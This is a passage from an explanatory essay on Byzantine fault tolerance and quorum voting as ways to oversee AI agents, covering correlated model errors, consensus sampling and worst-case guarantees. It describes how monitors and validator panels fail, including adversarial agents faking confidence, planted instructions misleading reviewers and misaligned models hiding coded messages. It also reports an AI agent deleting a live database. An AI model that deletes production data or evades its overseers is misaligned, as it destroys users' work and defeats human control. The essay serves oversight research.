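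Suppose five machines each keep a copy of PocketOS's bookings, and up to two may crash. When a customer makes a booking, the system can wait for only three machines to confirm it, because the other two may be down. When someone later looks up the booking, the system again waits for three replies. Any two groups of three of the five machines share at least one machine, so at least one reply comes from a machine that recorded the booking.

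If the two faulty machines can do anything, that one shared machine may be faulty and report that the booking doesn't exist. With seven machines, the system can wait for five to reply. Any two groups of five share at least three machines, and since at most two are faulty, at least one of the three is working correctly. Six machines would not be enough, because the system could wait for only four, and two groups of four might share only the two faulty machines.

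More generally, two groups of n - f machines share at least n - 2f. For crashes, one shared machine is enough, so n must be at least 2f + 1. For arbitrary faults, up to f of the shared machines may be faulty, so n must be at least 3f + 1. This overlap is necessary, but a protocol still has to use it. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the machines exchange several rounds of messages to agree on the order of requests, and the user's computer accepts an answer once f + 1 machines have given it, since at least one of them must be working correctly.

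The original algorithm required many messages. With seven generals and two traitors, the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. Castro and Liskov later built a practical replicated file service that ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one in normal operation. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) reports later tests with four and seven machines, in which speeds ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower than existing file services that kept a single copy, so the main overhead was the extra machines.

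Seven machines would not have saved the PocketOS database, because all seven would have agreed on the delete command and carried it out. Lamport and colleagues point out that their algorithm ensures only that every processor uses the same input, which may be meaningless. Castro and Liskov warn that a faulty user could fill a shared file with garbage, and they rely on access controls to limit the damage.

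### Hardware faults that look like deceit

The best argument for merging error and intent is that machines have accidentally behaved as a traitor would. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003), Kevin Driscoll and colleagues complained that people who design and maintain critical systems still had misconceptions about Byzantine faults, including about whether they occur. NASA's *Test Stories* (2012), a collection edited by Driscoll, describes several real cases.

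On 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was loading fuel, one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and the launch team stopped the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two disagreed as well. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to the computers, which were all healthy. The crack made some of the pulses too short, and the computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity. The least sensitive receiver missed the pulses first, and the others missed them too as the crack widened. Four computers were enough to tolerate a fault like this, but the shuttle's fault-handling software was not designed correctly for it.

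In another case, experimenters exposed a communications chip, designed for cars and later also used in aircraft, to heavy ions from radioactive decay. The ions flipped some bits in the registers that controlled the chip's timing, so it transmitted slightly too early or too late. When a message came early, chips with fast clocks accepted it and chips with slow clocks rejected it, which split the network into two groups that no longer communicated with each other. In several runs, the faulty chip kept transmitting and dividing the remaining chips until the whole system failed.

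These were ordinary physical faults, and a designer who ruled out contradictory messages because nobody on board had a reason to lie would have missed them. A threat model for accidents must therefore include behaviour that looks like deceit. Accidents may still need less protection than attacks, because an attacker can time errors for the worst moment and change behaviour when engineers begin to investigate, which the cracked diode could not do.

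Accidents and attacks may also need different remedies. *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004) argues that cryptography is not a useful solution to Byzantine faults in actual systems, and that most solutions need a circuit that turns an ambiguous signal into a clear one. Signing a message does not make a weak signal readable. But a circuit that only cleans up signals would not stop an intruder from sending clear, contradictory messages over separate lines.

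### The limit on the number of faults

The guarantee holds only while no more than f machines are faulty, and the protocol cannot check whether this is so. If three of seven machines are faulty, they may be able to mislead the other four undetected.

An engineer can calculate the risk from independent random faults. If each of seven machines has a 1% chance of being faulty at a given time, the chance that three or more are faulty together is about one in 29,000. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a bug common to all seven affects them at once, this common-mode failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause, is about 29 times as likely as three or more independent faults. Castro and Liskov say that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, and that their protocol cannot mask a software error that occurs on every machine at the same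 time. An attacker who finds such a bug can use it on all seven machines.

The standard response to the risk of machines failing together is to make them differ. Castro and Liskov suggest using different administrators, locations and configurations, and an extension of their system lets the machines run different software. The same risk arises when AI models vote on each other's work, since copies of one model share its defects.

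An attacker can also take over machines one at a time, and one who captured a machine a month would control three of the seven by the third month. Castro and Liskov therefore restore each machine periodically, even if nobody suspects it. The limit of f then applies only to a short period, which can be as little as a few minutes, rather than to the system's whole life. Restoring a machine helps less if the intruder's way in is still open.

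### Correct answers, delivered too slowly

In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) tested what happens when someone tries to disrupt these protocols. In normal operation, Castro and Liskov's system handled 61,710 requests a second on their equipment. Throughput fell to zero when a single faulty user sent requests with codes that the leading machine could verify but the others could not.

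The code was partly at fault. By design, the protocol should have stalled, replaced its leader and then made some progress, but the prototype kept replacing leaders without recovering. The design itself was also vulnerable to a slow leader. When the leader delayed its messages by one millisecond, throughput fell to 5,041 requests a second, and a delay of 100 milliseconds cut it to 1,097. The leader was still just fast enough to avoid replacement. An overloaded machine might cause a similar delay by accident, but a saboteur could also target a particular user. When a leader ignored one user's requests until it had received them nine times, that user's throughput fell to about one request a second, while the others averaged 1,446 each.

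The protocols' guarantee of correct answers still held, because their designers had proved it for arbitrary faults. They had proved much less about speed. According to Clement and colleagues, designers had followed a well-known maxim that the normal case must be fast and the worst case need only make some progress. That may be acceptable for a file service, but it would be little use to an overseer whose monitor had to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

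Clement and colleagues built an alternative, Aardvark, that leaves out any optimisation for normal conditions that would reduce performance under attack. Users sign their requests with full digital signatures, each pair of machines has its own network connection, and the system replaces a leader whose throughput falls too far below the recent best. Aardvark's peak throughput was 38,667 requests a second, 37% below that of Castro and Liskov's system, but it still processed 37,903 a second when the leader tried to delay messages by 100 milliseconds. Throughput fell much further, to 7,873 requests a second, when a user flooded the network.

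Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) similarly concluded in *Prime* that a protocol can be correct in the traditional sense but of limited practical use under attack, because faulty machines can make it extremely slow. Designing for arbitrary behaviour protects only the properties the designer chooses to guarantee.

### Counting different faults separately

Lamport and colleagues concluded that the only way to reduce the resources needed was to make assumptions about the type of failure. If every fault is treated as arbitrary, five or six machines tolerate no more faults than four, and the extra machines make the system less reliable because there are more of them to fail. If machines fail only by crashing, however, six can survive more failures than four.

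In 1988 Thambidurai and Park proposed a model that counts three kinds of fault separately. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, call them manifest, symmetric and arbitrary. Every healthy receiver can recognise a manifest fault, such as a missing message or a failed checksum. A machine with a symmetric fault sends the same wrong value to everyone, while one with an arbitrary fault may send different values to different receivers. The categories describe what receivers see, not the cause of the fault, so a crash caused by an attacker still counts as manifest. Thambidurai and Park had called the two more serious kinds "malicious", a term Lincoln and Rushby found unhelpful.

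To tolerate a arbitrary, s symmetric and b manifest faults at once, the number of machines n must satisfy

n > 2a + 2s + b + m

where m is the number of times the machines relay each other's messages, and must be at least a. With arbitrary faults alone, m equals a and the formula gives the familiar 3a + 1. With six machines and one round of relaying, Lincoln and Rushby's algorithm tolerates any one of these combinations:

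| Arbitrary faults | Symmetric faults | Manifest faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

The last row comes from a separate proof for systems with only manifest faults. The original algorithm, which treats every fault as arbitrary, is guaranteed to tolerate only one fault of any kind with six machines. It would need ten machines to guarantee tolerance of the three faults in the second row.

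The saving depends on putting each fault in the right category. Suppose the designers of a six-machine system expect one arbitrary fault and two manifest ones, but one of the supposedly manifest faults turns out to be arbitrary. With two arbitrary faults and one manifest fault, the formula requires two rounds of relaying and at least eight machines. A machine that crashes halfway through sending its messages is easy to misclassify. The fault looks like a simple crash, but some receivers have the machine's value and others don't, so Lincoln and Rushby count it as arbitrary. The shuttle's diode caused the same kind of problem, because one computer could read a pulse that was too short for another. To guard against such surprises, Lincoln and Rushby treat any fault that fits no other category as arbitrary.

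Separate categories also make the algorithm harder to get right. Thambidurai and Park published theirs with a proof, but Lincoln and Rushby found that it could fail with only two faults among five machines. Suppose the sender crashes and one of the four receivers has an arbitrary fault. The three healthy receivers report an error to each other, while the faulty one sends each of them a different ordinary value. The algorithm discards errors before the vote, so each healthy receiver is left with only the faulty machine's value, and all three end up with different values. Lincoln and Rushby then wrote convincing but flawed proofs for incorrect repairs, and found a correct algorithm only when they used a computer to check every step.

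Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, divide machines by motive instead. They considered a service in which people store backups on each other's computers. Every participant might want to save disk space by discarding other people's files, so it would be unrealistic to assume a limit on the number of cheats. In their model, altruistic participants follow the protocol even when they would gain by departing from it. Rational participants depart from it only when they gain a net benefit, according to preferences the designer knows. Byzantine participants may do anything.

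The protocol gives rational participants an incentive to be honest. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, it has produced signed proof of its misconduct, and the others can punish it. Computers that fail to send expected messages lose service, and those that respond late have to do extra work. This allows any number of participants to be rational, provided that at most (n - 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine. Tolerating two Byzantine participants therefore requires a group of at least eight. The prototype handled 15 requests a second, which was enough for backups.

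In return, the designer must make strong assumptions about what participants want. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants benefit from the service in the long run and do not collude, and that a trusted authority controls who may join. They count participants as Byzantine if they collude or pursue aims the designer does not know. A misaligned model would usually count as Byzantine, because its developer would not know its aims well enough to give it an incentive to be honest. If a designer had wrongly counted many copies of such a model as rational, all of them would have to be reclassified at once, and the group could exceed its limit on Byzantine participants even though no machine had broken down.

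## Can several AI models check one another in the same way?

A company that doesn't trust its AI agent could have several models review each action and let the agent proceed only if enough of them agree. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building critical AI systems this way. They would run 3f + 1 models on the same input to tolerate f faulty ones, and isolate the models so that each can influence the others only through its vote. The system would act on the result of a consensus protocol such as Castro and Liskov's. Tolerating one faulty model would take four models, and so roughly four times the computation.

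In Castro and Liskov's system, healthy machines all run the same fixed rules, so they give the same answer to the same request, and a machine that differs must be faulty. Two healthy AI models may word their answers differently or choose different but equally good actions, so a model that differs isn't necessarily faulty. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the answers to a few options, such as "brake" or "continue", before the vote. Their paper describes a design but doesn't test it.

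A wrong majority is harder to deal with. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. That is right if the fifth module is faulty, but it could kill someone if the fifth is the only one that is correct. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a majority vote can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects. But if any one module could stop the car, a single faulty module could stop it for no reason.

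The 3f + 1 bound does not help if more than f modules are wrong, as would happen if four reviewers all confused staging with production. deVadoss and Artzt warn that modules with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They recommend using models with different designs, training data, hardware and vendors, so the value of their proposal depends on whether such models make different mistakes.

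### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a form of weighted voting works when six out of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. The classical bound allows only two out of seven. These figures are compatible because "faulty" meant something much milder in the experiment than it does in the classical bound.

The faulty agents were weaker models. Zheng and colleagues grouped six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with one GPT-4o-mini in one version, and six copies of Llama 3 with one Llama 3.1 in another. In their published prompts, they asked every agent to be helpful and told none to lie. For each task, they picked ten questions that the stronger model handled well and the weaker one handled badly.

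Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In the Llama version, the scores came from a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and was trained on answers marked right or wrong. At the start, one answer in seven was correct, as one would expect if the strong model were always right and the six weak ones always wrong. When every agent could see all the others, all seven ended up answering every question correctly. This is good evidence that a probe can identify one correct answer among six honest mistakes.

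In the GPT version, the models stated their own confidence. With all the agents connected, 70% of their first answers to the mathematics questions were correct, so the supposedly faulty models must have been right at least 65% of the time. Voting raised the figure to 90%. On the other task, which used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, the group chose an acceptable answer only 30% of the time.

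The classical bound has to hold whatever the faulty agents do. Six adversarial agents could agree on a wrong answer and report the same confidence as the one honest agent. Someone who saw only the seven messages could not then tell which agent to believe.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated-confidence method, which had seemed to cope with six faulty agents, against a single agent that lied. The group had four strong models, two weaker ones and an adversary that gave wrong answers and always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with all the agents connected, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before they conferred to 14.3% afterwards. On mathematics problems it fell less, from 52.7% to 42.3%.

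Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards a limited number of those that score worse than its own, and then revises its answer. On the commonsense questions, accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the agents conferred. The method covers both error and intent, because Lee and colleagues count an agent as Byzantine if it follows the protocol but errs or if it deliberately breaks the protocol. They prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as well as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the guarantee is only about scores, and a wrong answer will score well if the agent scoring it has the same blind spot as the agent that made the mistake.

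### Different authors, the same mistakes

Engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes in ordinary software by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Teams that work separately can still make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

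Language models have an additional reason to err together, since they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
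|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

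Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options, which would mislead unrelated people too, but the cause makes no difference to an overseer who counts votes. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

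Accurate models also agree more often simply because each question has only one right answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure of similarity that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, if two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on just over 1%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

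Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges favoured models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

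These are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that to show that similarity causes the bias, they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. The models in both studies are well behind today's best. If the trend has continued, current models share more of their errors, but the studies cannot show whether it has.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The mean correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.77. If n forecasters have errors of similar size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

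n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 1.3.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Three people who answered "about 50%" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared defect.

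### When every reviewer follows the rules

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe a panel of AI validators that reviews a request to give an account write access to a live system. Every validator sees the same request, replies on time and signs a single vote. Enough of them approve the request for it to pass, but the change breaches a boundary meant to protect the system. No validator broke the protocol, so the protocol doesn't detect the mistake.

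He and Yu therefore count mistaken validators separately from Byzantine ones. Their conditions use five numbers:

- N is the number of validators.
- q is the number of approvals that an action needs.
- f is the largest number of validators that may be Byzantine.
- e is the largest number of the other validators that will wrongly approve the same bad action.
- u is the largest number of the other validators that will fail to approve a good action, because they reject it, abstain or reply too late.

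The panel then has to meet three conditions:

| Aim | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: no bad action passes | q > f + e | Byzantine and mistaken validators together must fall short of the threshold. |
| Agreement: two conflicting actions cannot both pass | 2q - N > f | Two groups of q validators share at least 2q - N members, and only Byzantine ones vote for both actions. |
| Progress: a good action can pass | q ≤ N - f - u | The remaining validators must be enough to approve it. |

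Suppose one validator may be Byzantine, three others may wrongly approve the same bad action, and another may fail to approve a good one, so f = 1, e = 3 and u = 1. Validity requires more than four approvals, so the threshold q must be at least five. Progress requires five validators besides the Byzantine one and the one that fails to approve, so the panel size N must be at least seven. A panel of seven with a threshold of five also satisfies agreement, because 2q - N = 3, which is more than f.

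If the operator instead treats every wrong vote as malicious, the panel has to tolerate four Byzantine validators, and the classical bound requires thirteen validators in total. Counting mistaken and malicious validators separately requires six fewer, because a mistaken validator still signs only one vote and so can help a bad action pass but not two conflicting actions at once.

The saving depends on knowing e and u, which an operator has to estimate by testing the panel on requests with known correct answers. He and Yu treat f as a worst-case limit, but e and u as statistical limits that the panel may exceed with some small stated probability. They give an example with invented figures for two panels of seven validators, each with one possible Byzantine member. In a panel of identical models, five validators may wrongly approve a bad action (e = 5) and two may fail to approve a good one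 (u = 2). Validity then requires all seven approvals, but progress allows a threshold of at most four, so no threshold works. In a mixed panel with e = 2 and u = 1, a threshold of five works.

Some evidence suggests that mixed panels help. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that reviews proposed changes to computer infrastructure with a panel of validators. The validators use different models and have different roles, and some can veto a change. In the paper's tests, single validators approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. Those figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, however, which an attacker would probably seek out.

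"The Honest Quorum Problem" (He and Yu) warns that an average error budget can fail once an opponent chooses the cases. Even if only one bad request in 1,000 gets wrongful approval from more than three of the honest validators, an attacker who discovers what those requests have in common can send only requests of that kind. The operator must then either use a value of e that holds for every request the attacker could choose or count the validators that the attacker can influence as Byzantine.

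An attacker may also be able to create exceptional requests. The validators all read the same evidence, so instructions planted in it could mislead several at once, even ones from different developers. If five were misled instead of three, the panel would need nine validators and a threshold of seven. If every honest validator approved the bad action, e would equal N - f, and validity would require more approvals than there are validators, whatever the panel's size.

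Testing cannot easily rule this out. If a panel makes no serious error on 500 randomly chosen bad requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Adding more copies of the same model does not help either. He and Yu show that if one shared cause would make enough validators approve a bad action, the chance of a bad approval is at least as high as the chance of that cause occurring.

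They also prove that counting votes cannot by itself guarantee that an action is right. The panel needs something more, such as a reliable limit on its shared errors or a trusted way to check the action itself. At PocketOS, an ordinary program that checked which service was using the volume could have blocked the deletion without using a model.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine models that doesn't require anyone to recognise a harmful answer. This could matter if a model hid a coded message in ordinary text or a subtle weakness in a program. The method uses the probability each model assigns to each possible answer. A safe model would be very unlikely to produce the same coded message by itself, even if it could not detect the message in another model's answer.

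Suppose the overseer has k models and hopes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method picks one model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates how likely each of the k models would have been to give that answer. It then accepts the answer with a probability of

average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k probabilities

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains.

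The chance of drawing a particular answer in one attempt is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can be no higher than the average for the s safest models, whichever they are. Adding this up over all harmful answers and allowing for R attempts guarantees that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the s safest models' average chance of producing one.

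For example, suppose there are five models, s is three, and the method makes up to ten attempts. If the three safest models would each give a harmful answer to a certain prompt one time in a million, the combined system will do so at most one time in 100,000. This holds even if an attacker designed the other two models, because the guarantee doesn't depend on why a model is unsafe. It also holds for each prompt, rather than only on average. But the overseer must calculate the probabilities correctly and draw answers according to them. A model that always gave a harmful answer while reporting a tiny probability for it could get the answer accepted, much as the lying agent exploited stated confidence.

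The method abstains when the models overlap too little. If each attempt has probability a of producing an accepted answer, the method abstains after R attempts with probability (1 - a)^R. With ten attempts, it abstains about 11% of the time if a is 20%, and 90% of the time if a is 1%. The safe models therefore need to give reasonably high probabilities to the same answers. This is easier for a short command than for a long essay, because two models that offer the same advice in different words count as disagreeing. An attacker who controls some of the models can make the method abstain more often by having them give good answers almost no probability.

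The safe models must overlap on good answers but not on bad ones. If all five models mistake a live volume for a staging one, they may all give the delete command a high probability, and the method will probably accept it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no protection when every model is unsafe, and that the risk can build up with repeated use. Even if the chance of a harmful answer is capped at 1 in 100,000 per prompt, that still allows an average of ten harmful answers over a million prompts.

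## When does oversight need a worst-case guarantee?

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir proved a bound for consensus sampling that applies to each prompt separately. Most reliability figures for AI systems are averages over many prompts, so they can be high even if the system fails every time on one of those prompts.

Let L(x) be the expected harm when a system faces case x, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average-case guarantee limits the mean of L over cases drawn from a distribution D. A worst-case guarantee limits L for every case in a set S:

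average case: E[L(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

worst case: L(x) ≤ ε, for every x in S

Suppose a million kinds of support ticket are equally common, and an agent deletes the database whenever it reads one particular kind. Its average failure rate is one in a million, but its failure rate on that kind of ticket is 100%. A test on 10,000 random tickets would miss the problem 99% of the time.

A limit on average harm restricts the harm in an individual case only if that case is common enough. A case that makes up a share D(x) of the total and has expected harm L(x) adds D(x) × L(x) to the average. If the average can be at most ε, L(x) can be at most ε / D(x). When ε is one in a million, a type of ticket that makes up 1% of the total can cause a deletion at most once in 10,000 times. For a type that makes up one ticket in a million or fewer, the limit is at least 100%, so it has no effect.

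Real models fail in clusters. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested several language models on school mathematics problems with varying details and found that the failures were systematic. By sampling the failure-prone problems more heavily, they measured reliability with up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

### Between the average and the maximum

A worst-case guarantee is equivalent to an average-case guarantee that holds for every distribution over S, because an opponent could choose the distribution that contains only the worst case. Intermediate guarantees hold for some of the distributions an opponent might choose, but not all. For example, if an opponent can make each case at most C times as common as it is in D, the average harm rises at most C-fold. If C is 1,000, a failure rate of one in a million rises to at most one in 1,000.

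| Guarantee | What it limits | How the cases arise |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | The mean of L(x) | At random from D |
| High probability | The share of cases in which L(x) exceeds a stated level | At random from D |
| Smoothed | The mean of L after random noise has altered x, for every x in S | An opponent picks x, then chance alters it |
| Bounded opponent | L(x′) for every x′ within a distance r of an ordinary case x | An opponent alters x by at most r |
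| Regret | Total harm over T cases, minus the total for the best alternative in a stated set | An opponent may pick the whole sequence |
| Worst case | L(x) for every x in S | An opponent picks x |

The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* criticises current benchmarks for giving a single score without confidence bounds on the riskiest conversations. A high-probability bound might state that 99.9% of conversations stay below a certain level of harm, but it would leave the remaining 0.1% unrestricted, and an attacker could aim for those. If the probability comes instead from the overseer's own random choices, as in a secret random audit, the bound can hold for every case.

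Worst-case guarantees exist for language models, but only against attackers who can change very little of the prompt. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen (2025) proves a guarantee for a defence that averages results over many randomly altered copies of a prompt. An attacker who controls only a few words can shift that average slightly at most. In one case, the guarantee covers any attack that changes about two tokens (words or parts of words) on average, or adds about six at the end. The instructions planted in a support ticket would be much longer.

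Smoothed analysis lets the opponent choose a case but then changes it slightly at random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain why the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm, is fast in practice although contrived inputs make it extremely slow. An overseer can add random changes deliberately. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. If an attack needs one exact string out of 10,000 similar ones, random changes will nearly always break it. They do little against a broad weakness, such as confusing staging with production, that many differently worded tickets could trigger.

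SmoothLLM's certificate originally relied on a strict assumption about how easily attacks break. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces that assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This makes the certificate more believable for attacks like those in the data, but the estimate may not hold for a new kind of attack.

Regret bounds give an opponent the most freedom to choose the cases. Suppose a monitor consults ten classifiers and gradually gives more weight to those that have made fewer errors. Over T cases, a standard algorithm of this kind makes at most √(T × ln 10 / 2) more errors than the best of the ten, on average over its own random choices. That is about 107 extra errors in 10,000 cases and 1,073 in a million, so the excess falls from 1.1% of cases to 0.1%. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, provided that the monitor learns the right answer after each one.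 However, it limits only the total, so a system that finished training 1,000 errors below the bound could get the next 1,000 cases wrong without exceeding it.

### Planning for the worst, with and without an opponent

The most direct reason to demand a worst-case guarantee is that something is optimising against the overseer. Suppose ten able people review the plans of a misaligned model that is cleverer than they are. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible plans would be disastrous, the model can search for the ones that the reviewers would miss.

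Bad outcomes can also be likely without anyone seeking them. Training might produce any of a large number of models that score well, and most of these might have unintended aims. But training does not select models for being harmful, so if half of the candidates were harmless, the developer would have roughly an even chance of getting a harmless one. The risk here depends on the proportion of bad options, whereas a capable opponent needs to find only one.

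Irreversible harm and a very large number of trials can also justify worst-case reasoning, even without an adversary. An agent that makes a million decisions a day, and on average destroys something irreplaceable in one of every million, has a 63% chance of doing so on the first day. To keep the chance below 1% over a year, the rate would have to be below about one in 36 billion. If the cases keep coming from the same distribution, a low enough average rate can meet that target without a limit on every case. But ordinary testing can't confirm a rate that low, and distributions change, so an overseer may still need worst-case reasoning.

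A long list of separate, unlikely failures can have the same effect. If a hundred independent failures each have a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 39%. It may be worth dealing with each of them, even if it sounds far-fetched.

Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although this is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Worst-case assumptions can also simplify a problem, since nobody has to describe normal conditions.

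Some arguments for pessimism are about how to spend effort. If progress raises the chance of success along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, a little more progress helps about 25 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. People should therefore prepare for worlds where the chance is near 50%, which are worse than an optimist expects and better than a pessimist expects. People also tend to underestimate how long plans take and how often they fail, but they can correct for this with a more accurate estimate, which need not be the worst case.

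An overseer who wants a worst-case guarantee might accept occasional confusion and try to rule out only the competent pursuit of harm, rather than require good behaviour in every situation. A confused agent may act erratically, and an attacker may exploit that, but its errors do not systematically serve an unintended aim, whereas a misaligned agent may pursue such an aim competently. The two kinds overlap, because an agent that very effectively pursues a slightly mistaken idea of what its user wants is partly confused and partly misaligned.

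One way to look for competent misbehaviour is to train an adversary to find inputs that cause it, then train the model on those inputs. If the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, a year's search reaches the 24th, and a thousand times as much computing adds only about ten more. Users might collectively search much further. Another way is to inspect the model's internals. Training develops only abilities that the model uses during training, so the abilities behind competent misbehaviour should be active then, even if the model does not misbehave. An inspector might still overlook them, and a model that generalises well could combine ordinary skills in a new and harmful way. The last way is to prove that no input causes the failure, which requires defining the failure precisely.

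### Objections to worst-case aims

A worst-case guarantee may be unattainable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites attacks on game-playing systems that were superhuman in ordinary play, and warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance. If so, an overseer who insists on a worst-case guarantee for the model itself may never approve any model.

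A measure based only on the maximum can also be useless for choosing between systems. If every available agent deletes the database on at least one kind of ticket, they all have a maximum of 1, so an agent that fails on one kind scores the same as an agent that fails on all of them. An agent that refuses every task gets a perfect score. Regret bounds avoid part of this problem by comparing a system with the best available alternative, a standard that may be achievable even when good performance in every case is not.

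Aiming for a worst-case guarantee can also draw effort away from more likely failures. Suppose a company's agents accidentally delete ten databases a year, and the company expects one deliberate attack over ten years, which would delete one database. Over those ten years, a simple confirmation step that halved the accidents would save fifty databases, while a perfect defence against the attack would save one. This comparison assumes that attackers do not try more often once they learn of a weakness.

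### A model that proves its answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, avoid having to guarantee the model's behaviour in every case. They put the worst-case guarantee on a separate program, the verifier, which people write by hand and analyse mathematically. The model receives a question x, gives an answer y, and must then prove to the verifier that y is correct, possibly by answering several rounds of questions. The verifier accepts or rejects, and has to meet two conditions:

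- Completeness: for every question, an honest prover can always get the correct answer accepted.
- Soundness: for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can get that answer accepted with a probability higher than s.

Soundness holds even if the prover knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power, so it covers confused, manipulated and misaligned models equally. Completeness requires only that an honest prover exists, so the developer still has to train a model to behave like one. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β, averaged over questions from a stated distribution, the model is correct with probability at least β - s, because every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

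Amit and colleagues tried this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here -1 and 3, for which -1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no valid pair would exist, because 84 and 30 are multiples of 6 and so is every such sum. For this task, s is zero.

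The experiment, which *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) (an earlier title of the same paper) also reports, used a small language model and 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in its training data:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
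| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

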